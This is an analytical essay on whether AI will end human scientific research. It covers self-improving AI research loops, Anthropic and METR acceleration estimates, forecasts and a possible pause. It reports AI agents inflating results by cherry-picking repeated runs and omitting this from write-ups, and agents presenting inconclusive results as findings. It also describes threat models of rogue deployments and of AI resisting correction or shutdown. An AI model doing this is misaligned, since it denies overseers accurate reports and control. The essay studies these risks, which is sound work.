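Chess and Go are the usual examples of activities that people continued after machines beat them. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. Mollick points out that we still play chess even though computers beat us easily. Players also learn from the machines, using them to prepare openings and find their mistakes. But Lee retired three years after his match and gave the superiority of AI as one reason.

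People pay for these games because they enjoy playing and watching them. Amateurs buy lessons, club memberships and subscriptions to websites. Spectators attract advertisers and sponsors, and in Japan newspapers have long sponsored the main Go titles. All these people want to see what a person can do, rather than the best possible moves, which they could get from a free program. The rules forbid players to use a computer during a game.

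Research funders mostly want results, and patients who need a drug do not mind who discovered it. If AI can do research better and more cheaply than people, a government that banned it from its laboratories would get fewer drugs for its money. Chess fans pay to watch people play even though computers play better, but a health ministry has no similar reason to pay people to do biology.

Some kinds of science could still be supported partly as chess is, by hobbyists and by teaching. Amateur astronomers and naturalists already pay for their own hobby. Mathematics costs little to do, many people love it, and students pay to learn it from mathematicians, who do research when they aren't teaching. Tuition could keep supporting them as long as students want human teachers. It would not pay for a particle accelerator, and probably not for nearly as many researchers as there are now. Far fewer people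 worldwide make a living from chess prizes than begin a doctorate in the United States each year.

### Universities without discoveries to make

Mol offers a reason to pay for human experts besides entertainment. Even if computers produce all the answers, people will want to decide which questions matter, and they will need to trust the answers, explain them to one another and apply them. A society that stopped training experts would depend on a small elite with powerful computers, and hardly anyone could check what the elite said. Mol therefore wants universities to focus on education and deep understanding and leave the race for discoveries to AI companies. Mol also wants universities to prepare to run their own AI models, so that a company cannot cut them off or raise the price.

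D'Agostino, who has a doctorate from Dartmouth, makes a similar case for keeping the small mathematics programme there. D'Agostino thinks a doctorate should also produce people who can understand mathematics, teach it and explain it to the public.

This is a better argument than the comparison with chess, because it gives governments a practical reason to pay. It may not hold forever, since The Transmitter expects people to help check results only until readers trust AI more than they trust other people. But if AI companies or their models might mislead the public, that trust could be a mistake, and independent experts would be worth having even if they rarely found an error.

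The argument justifies paying people to understand research, but it justifies paying them to do research only if people cannot learn to judge discoveries without trying to make some. The experiments on learning suggest that they do need this practice. They could get much of it from problems that AI has already solved, as chess players learn from old games, but universities would then be teaching people to do research without producing new results.

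## What happens if AI research itself is automated

If AI took over the research that produces better AI, each improvement would speed up work on the next, and AI's capabilities could jump in every science at once. Universities can change their degrees, budgets and hiring rules over a decade or so, so they could adapt to slow change in AI, but they would have far less time to adapt to a jump like this.

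METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at today's rate happen within months. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Whether progress speeds up this much depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and whether researchers have enough computer chips to test them.

### The self-improvement loop

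AI researchers come up with ideas for training better models, write the code, run experiments on large numbers of chips and keep what works. Suppose AI agents take over all of this and need 12 months to make AI twice as fast at research. The improved AI then works on the next doubling at twice the speed, but that doubling takes more work because the easiest improvements are gone.

Suppose AI takes 12 months to double the speed of AI research. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so any number of them would fit into 48 months. Something else, such as a physical limit, would stop the process before then, but AI could improve enormously first. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and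 the third 27, so progress slows. Progress speeds up only if the work required grows less than twofold from one doubling to the next.

Limited computing power can keep AI research from accelerating, even if AI speeds up the thinking and coding. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, with half spent on thinking and coding and half on experiments limited by chip time. If the number of chips stays the same and each doubling needs 1.5 times as much of both kinds of work as the last, the experiments take six months, then nine, then 13.5.

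| Growth in work per doubling | Experiments | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Speed up with AI | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 times | Speed up with AI | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | Speed up with AI | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 times | Limited by a fixed number of chips | 12 months | 13.5 | 16.9 | 22.8 |

The number of chips is not fixed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If the chips available for experiments multiplied at that rate, the loop in the last row would eventually settle at one doubling about every five months, the time it takes the number of chips to grow by half. That would be fast but steady progress, not an explosion. AI might also learn to get more out of each experiment, which would loosen the limit.

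Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole economy, once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times the effort. With that value, the second doubling would take four years and the loop would end almost as soon as it began. But AI software may be much easier to improve than the average technology. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

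Experts also disagree about how much AI progress speeds up while AI is only making researchers faster, before it takes over their work completely. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses Anthropic's estimate that its staff's productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times those it had observed for overall progress to double. Redwood interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough. Companies usually report how much faster their staff work, so this disagreement makes it unclear whether a reported gain means that AI progress is speeding up a lot or hardly at all.

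### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Anthropic has published more about this than its competitors. In June, The Next Web reported the company's statement that Claude wrote 80% of its code (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). By September the share was over 90%, according to Anthropic's October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer was also contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

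These figures measure code output and, like other output figures, can overstate progress. Nobody thinks Anthropic's models were improving 45 times as fast. Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI has already automated a major component of AI research, because coding takes up so much of it. That seems right, but by the speed-up formula, the remaining components then limit how much faster research can go.

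A more relevant measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures that would let the public follow the automation of AI research. The other two cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

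Anthropic's own models produced the 26% figure by rating how far AI had led each piece of work. Using models is the only practical way to rate so many tasks, but a model may overrate another model's contribution. The figure also depends on what counts as leading. Anthropic said earlier, according to The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. If Claude made over 90% of these decisions but led only about a quarter of the work, most of the decisions must have been small. The rise from under 1% in six months is probably more informative than either level, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout.

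Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement by asking it to propose a better next step than the human researcher had chosen at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People make their worst choices at difficult points, so Claude might do less well against them on easier ones. Even so, research consists largely of choosing what to do next, and a model that does this well needs less supervision.

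OpenAI gave an example of this loop in July, when it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The Decoder describes the prompt as fairly vague and the work as autonomous. The 81-page document that OpenAI published about the new models does not mention Sol's role in post-training Luna, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work people did.

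### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

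Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic may really have pulled ahead, or its older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

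METR's estimate is higher than the one Anthropic had given the public. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. That is trivially different from 2, but Anthropic uses such a threshold as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

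People's own estimates are less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI tools, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR found some reasons to suspect that even the lower figures were too high.

### Epoch AI's invention test

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a report published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI can invent something when left alone. The testers picked a training method that people had recently invented, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They chose two leading models that had never seen the paper describing it, and asked each to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet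 access.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. The 15% accounts for how much Sol's method slowed training; without that adjustment, the figure is 35%. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying older methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Suppose a useless method scores between 48 and 52 depending on luck, and the existing method averages 50. After ten runs, the best score will probably be above 51, and the useless method will appear to work. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, a company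 that uses such agents has to check all their work, which takes up some of the time they save.

Newer models did better, partly because they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same and gave up after several failed experiments. Even these models fell short, which suggests that AI had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out. But this was a test of only one invention, and most researchers never come up with a method that good.

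### Two papers rejected by the people who knew the answers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for model usage, and additional computing power for experiments. The teams then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

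They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results that proved little, and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

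The agents had also asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times. These AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the human experts later found, and they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A good supervisor would have told a doctoral student after the first such review that the experiment needed redesigning.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question, but the scores were so low that a little bias would hardly matter. Two papers are a very small sample, though GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions.

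These failures are compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's researchers can choose the question, notice when an approach is hopeless and leave the engineering to Claude, so AI can speed up their work but not replace them. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents already beat experts at AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as making a small model train faster. AI can therefore automate AI research that a computer can grade, as one would expect from mathematics, but not open-ended research. Both tests used models from the summer, and stronger ones have since come out. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, set a record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and scored above the earlier trend.

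### The forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project drastically shortened its forecasts. The group had previously published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about AI that improves itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would give up all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, before giving up AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

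Their most important evidence is METR's estimate. They calculate that if progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in the group's most aggressive model from three months earlier, an effect this large by November had less than a 4% chance. They then used several methods to forecast what comes next.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
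|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July to September 2027 |
| Continue the trend in Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much each benchmark point speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Continue the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Simulate many futures and keep those that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

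Several of the methods start from the same measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. By the same calculation, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.2 times if Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.4 times if it is three times as fast. METR considers both rates of progress possible.

The last row also uses only the few simulations that matched what has just happened, which the model had given less than a 4% chance. A model that gave it such a low chance may be wrong about something basic, and selecting the simulations that matched does not correct the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach strong conclusions. They also say they published in a hurry because the matter was urgent.

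There are other explanations for the acceleration. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies can switch to such models only once. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that an unusually large increase in computing power might explain one of the most impressive results, and that companies might not be able to sustain such increases. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

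That was before METR's assessment, which accounted for other causes and still found AI to be the main one. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. An AI researcher that can replace people must also do what the agents failed to do for Kirgis and colleagues, and nobody has shown that this ability is improving at the same rate. The forecast is a good reason for universities and governments to prepare for 2027, but a much weaker reason to expect the event then rather than in, say, 2030.

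### Machines in every field at once

If AI learned to do AI research better than people, it would not automatically be able to do biology or history. But its owners could then run millions of AI researchers, and could ask them, among other things, to build AI that is good at other subjects. Lifland and colleagues expect this to happen soon after AI research is automated, which is why they think AI is so likely to beat experts in almost everything before 2028.

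Researchers in every field would then face what mathematicians faced in 2026. A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2031, but on the group's forecast, AI would overtake the student's supervisor during the first or second year. Departments could not move students to subjects where AI is weak, as they might have done after the Navier–Stokes proof, because few such subjects would be left.

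Scientific progress would not speed up as sharply as AI's abilities, because growing cells and running clinical trials would still take time. Laboratories might therefore need more people to handle samples for a while, but AI would choose the questions and interpret the results. These people would work in science but would not be doing human research in the sense used here. Whether anyone else kept doing research would depend on whether funders wanted people to understand the results.

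### Loss of control

The argument that AI could end human research by force starts from how companies build it. They train models instead of programming them line by line, so they can't simply look up a model's goals. They test its behaviour, but a model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. If such a model then does the research that produces its successor, it can pass on the fault or make it worse, while the people in charge understand less and less of the work. An AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to prevent people from changing it or switching it off, because either would keep it from achieving those goals. If it were much more capable than people, it might succeed in preventing them.

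In a June essay on AI that improves itself without people, Anthropic warned that rare faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted by The Decoder. Lifland and colleagues go further. They think companies are not on course to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals.

Some evidence supports the early steps of the argument. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge. In Epoch AI's test, models exaggerated their own results, a fault that would be dangerous in an AI that reports on the safety of its successor.

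To cause a catastrophe, a few agents running in secret on a company's computers would still have to avoid discovery, get more computing power and then find a way to overpower people in the physical world. Jedlička calls such risks speculative, which is fair for these later steps, since nobody has observed them. The argument also assumes that an AI will pursue one goal consistently, but Owen and Bye could not rule out that their models were incoherent. Companies can also correct faults they find in one model before they train the next.

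How reassuring these objections are depends on how fast the loop runs. If each doubling takes longer than the last, people will have years to study and correct each generation of AI. If each doubling takes less time, an AI could go from hiding a few agents to outwitting its developers before anyone had finished investigating the first incident. METR found that the July models posed little risk, but that is almost no evidence about AI several doublings later.

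People could cause a catastrophe with AI that remains under human control, by using it to design a biological weapon or attack the systems a society depends on. Such an event might end research in the places it struck, but not everywhere. Only human extinction, or a collapse from which societies did not recover, would stop human research permanently.

### A pause and what it would cost

Governments or companies might halt AI development to avoid this. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, followed by an international agreement. Anthropic instead thinks the world should have the option to slow down or pause temporarily, with a way for each developer to verify that the others are doing the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

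In the US Congress, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would not have begun until mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best AI researchers. A regulator would also have to measure the growth of capabilities before limiting it. METR's figures for one company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and CSET notes that the public evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

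Science would continue under such limits, because researchers could keep using existing models, and most researchers are far from exhausting what these can do. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) predicts that people will keep finding new uses for AI even if its progress slows a lot. A pause would set mathematics back the most, since mathematicians have little to wait for besides better models, although they could use the time to explain the proofs they already have.

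In medicine, the harm from a pause depends on what better AI would do. In the ten-year drug programme used earlier, perfect AI would save only about ten weeks more than today's AI, so a one-year pause would hardly delay a drug already in development. But if better AI doubled the share of programmes that succeed, a company that would have started twenty successful drugs in a given year would start only ten without it. Many of the missing drugs would be developed after the pause, but too late for some patients.

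Suppose a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would on average save more lives than the delay lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction anywhere near that precisely, and a pause could even increase it if careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up. The calculation mainly shows why people who think a catastrophe is even slightly likely are willing to give up so much medical progress, while people who consider the danger imaginary find the idea outrageous.

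A carefully written rule could reduce the harm to science. AlphaFold and similar tools do one job and do not improve themselves, so a government could exempt them while limiting the general-purpose models that might. Co-Scientist would be harder to exempt because it depends on one of those general-purpose models.

### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

Officials have to plan before anyone settles these disputes. In June 2026, GO-Science, the British government's science office, published five scenarios for departments to test their policies against. It developed the first version in 2023 with over 70 experts, who chose five factors that were both important and uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The organisers threw out the contradictory ones, and the experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The new version adds a sixth factor, job losses.

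| Scenario | AI compared with people in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few adopt AI, and there is less disruption than expected |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | AI spreads widely, and safeguards fail to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved, and the economy booms |
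| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | AI works mostly without people, and many lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Developers race, neglect safety and lose reliable control |

Unlike the American librarians' 2024 exercise, these scenarios treat the speed of AI progress as uncertain. A research council could use them to decide how many five-year doctorates to fund. In Slow Burn, the new scientists would find jobs much like today's. In Augmented Growth, they would need to know how to supervise AI. In Take-Off, AI would do their work better than they could by the time they graduated, so the council might prefer shorter grants that it could redirect. A policy that works tolerably in all five scenarios is safer than one that works very well in Slow Burn but fails in the others.

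GO-Science gives no probabilities, so the council would still have to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off. The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, because they are meant for testing such policies. Officials can therefore ask how a pause would change Take-Off, but the scenario does not include the answer. If Lifland and colleagues are right, Take-Off would begin in 2027, which leaves officials less time to work it out than the title suggests.

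## How forecasts about AI and science have done

GO-Science did not assign probabilities to its scenarios for 2030, but other groups have estimated how likely similar futures are. Events in 2026 provided an early test of some of these estimates. The most useful estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly asked for forecasts about AI since June 2025.

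*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveys 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also surveys 60 superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics. It found no systematic differences between the four groups of experts, so economists were not especially sceptical of AI and people from industry were not especially enthusiastic.

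### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2030

The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

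The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP report, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, starting with how the question will be resolved. LEAP will use reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits two years after publication before considering a solution, under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018). A solution would therefore have had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, which Mayland thought very unlikely.

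For the later dates, Mayland relied most on Demis Hassabis, who had said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. Mayland thought that if he was wrong, he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, but OpenAI produced the first proof, for Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The Riemann proof followed in November. The median expert had given AI a 20% chance of solving one such problem over a period of more than five years, and it solved two in about 15 months.

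The forecasting question is still open, however. The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the Riemann proof on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the prize rules require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, so a computer check alone is not enough.

If LEAP follows the prize rules, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and Mayland will get an almost perfect score for forecasting 2%, even though AI solved two problems more than a year before the deadline. The answer for 2030 could also be "no", because Clay took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. But LEAP's question requires only a credible report from Clay that someone has found a solution, not a prize, so the Forecasting Research Institute could resolve the question sooner.

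### How to score a 20% forecast

LEAP grades probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for 2030 | Score if the answer is "yes" | Score if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (median expert) | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.2² = 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.4² = 0.16 |
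| 50% (a coin toss) | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |

If the answer is "yes", the median expert will score much worse than someone who said 50%, but 20% may still have been a good forecast. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events, and 20 of them happen. Their average score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Saying 40% each time would have given a worse score of 0.20, and saying 50% would have given 0.25. So 20% was the best forecast, even though it scored badly 20 times. We can't tell from a single event whether the experts were wrong or a good forecast happened to score badly.

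A "yes" would be some evidence for trusting Mayland over the median expert. Mayland thought a solution by 2030 was twice as likely as the median expert did, so anyone who had trusted the two equally should then trust Mayland twice as much as the median expert.

The early date counts against the experts more, because it makes bad luck a weaker excuse. If their 20% is spread evenly over the period to the end of 2030, the chance of a solution in the first year is about 4%. If they allowed for Clay's two-year wait, the solution had to come by the end of 2028, which raises the first-year chance to about 7%. Most of them also expected AI to improve, so they probably would have given the first year a lower chance than later ones. The second proof adds little to the case against them, because both proofs came from the same rapid improvement in AI.

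### Metaculus and its different questions

Anyone can enter forecasts on the website Metaculus. Its closest question to LEAP's is *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). The median date moved later as the event approached.

| When forecasters answered | Median date | Chance before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | 39% |
| August 2025 | August 2035 | 27% |
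| June 2026 | December 2035 | 26.5% |

Three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the median Metaculus forecast was still for a date more than nine years away. But only 14 people had answered the question in January 2025 and 17 in June 2026, so a few people joining or leaving could have moved the median a lot.

The terms are also stricter than LEAP's, since AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. Neither of the 2026 proofs clearly qualifies. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own paper describes the proof as joint work by mathematicians and AI models, and Alpöge guided Claude at first in its work on the Riemann hypothesis. The stricter terms explain part of the gap but probably not nine years of it, because a journal rarely takes that long to publish a correct proof.

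Other questions on the site produced very different answers. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asked who would solve the next problem, regardless of when. In November 2025, its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance. The median date for the next solution by anyone was then September 2031, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was December 2059. Yet the 182 people who answered Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by January 2025, together gave a 58% chance. Someone could therefore quote the 58% to show that forecasters had seen the proofs coming, or the 2059 date to show that they had not.

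### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

LEAP also described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. Each description covers research and many other activities, from writing novels to washing dishes.

| Scenario | What AI can do in research | Experts' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways. Breakthroughs still come from laboratories run by people. | 28% |
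| Moderate | Runs laboratories with human assistants and rapidly improves things like solar cells, without revolutionising them. | 49% |
| Rapid | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, and creates cancer cures tailored to individual patients. | 23% |

The Forecasting Research Institute first presented these figures as the chance of each scenario. Critics on an online forum objected that the question had instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

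Suppose one panellist is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and 70% will choose "moderate". The correct answer for "rapid" is then 30%, although this panellist sees no chance that most people will choose it. Another panellist sees a 30% chance of AI so powerful that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it. This person might also answer 30%, but would mean the probability that everyone chooses "rapid" rather than the share of colleagues who will.

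In December 2025 the institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". We therefore can't compare that figure directly with the 35% to 65% chance that Lifland and colleagues give to AI beating top experts at almost everything before 2028.

The critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It includes robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Someone who expected less had no matching option. One of the report's authors replied that panellists had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the level in the slow scenario.

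By December 2026, AI in mathematics had gone well beyond the slow scenario. Laboratory biology still fits that scenario fairly well, because people run the experiments. Panellists who have to choose one scenario in 2030 may also find that different fields fit different scenarios, and their choice will depend on which activities they consider most important.

### The 2026 update

LEAP asked again about AI's overall importance between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average forecast rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

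The experts still expected the most capable AI to take decades. They gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work in every occupation. If it arrives, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

A shorter-term forecast looked too low before the survey had closed. METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the year's expected progress had happened within three weeks.

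The survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced that AI had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, so the answers don't reflect how experts reacted to that result.

### Papers and drugs

In one of two questions about AI's spread through other sciences, LEAP asked experts to forecast the share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that are "AI-engaged", meaning that the abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI vocabulary. In 2022 the share was 3% in physics and medicine and 2% in materials science. Experts expected it to reach about 30% by 2030.

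To go from 3% to 30% in eight years, the share has to grow by about 33% a year. Stanford's *AI Index* found that the number of AI-related publications in the natural sciences rose by a little more than a quarter between 2024 and 2025. If the share grew by 25% a year from 2022, it would reach only about 18% in 2030, and it would probably grow more slowly because the total number of papers is rising too. The two sources count different things, and growth in a single year, before AI agents became common, is a poor guide to the rest of the decade. Still, the comparison suggests that experts may have expected too much here, although they expected too little in mathematics.

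Even an accurate count would not settle how much AI had changed research, because it would have the same weaknesses as other counts of AI papers. Researchers may also stop mentioning AI if it becomes ordinary enough, as they no longer mention using a computer.

The other question was about medicine, where forecasts are much harder to test. LEAP asked what share of sales of drugs newly approved in the United States would come from drugs discovered with AI. It counts a drug only if its discovery probably depended on AI capabilities that did not exist before 2023. For 2040, the median expert said 25% and the median superforecaster said 45%. A quarter of experts expected more than 50%, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

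The US regulator had not approved any such drug when the panel answered. Successful drugs take 10.5 years on average from the start of phase I trials to approval. The 2030 question covers drugs approved in 2029 or 2030, so a typical one would have entered trials between mid-2018 and mid-2020, before the AI in question existed. Only drugs developed unusually fast can count, so a low figure in 2030 would be very weak evidence of whether AI is good at finding drugs.

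Drugs relevant to the 2040 question will typically enter trials between mid-2028 and mid-2030, so chemists may not have designed most of them yet. One very successful drug could also distort the result, because a few drugs earn most of the money. Median sales in a drug's third year on the market are $260 million, while the mean is $600 million. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology within a decade isn't due yet either.

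### AI models as forecasters of science

AI might forecast science better than experts do. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 was the strongest overall. The results below are for advances published after its training data ended.

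| Task | GPT-5.4's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of four methods would lead to the advance | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Say whether the advance would happen by a given date | 49% correct | 57% by always answering "no" |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | None given |
| Say when the advance would appear | 9.5 months too late on average | None given |

In one example, researchers reported in December 2025 that a new type of compound strengthened the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. When asked whether this would happen by that month, GPT-5.4 answered "no" and gave November 2029 as the most likely date.

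The poor yes-or-no scores may reflect how the questions were written more than forecasting ability. Questions with the correct answer "no" were altered versions of real findings, often different in only one detail. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, even though the answers could have been in that data, so the test probably measures something besides forecasting ability.

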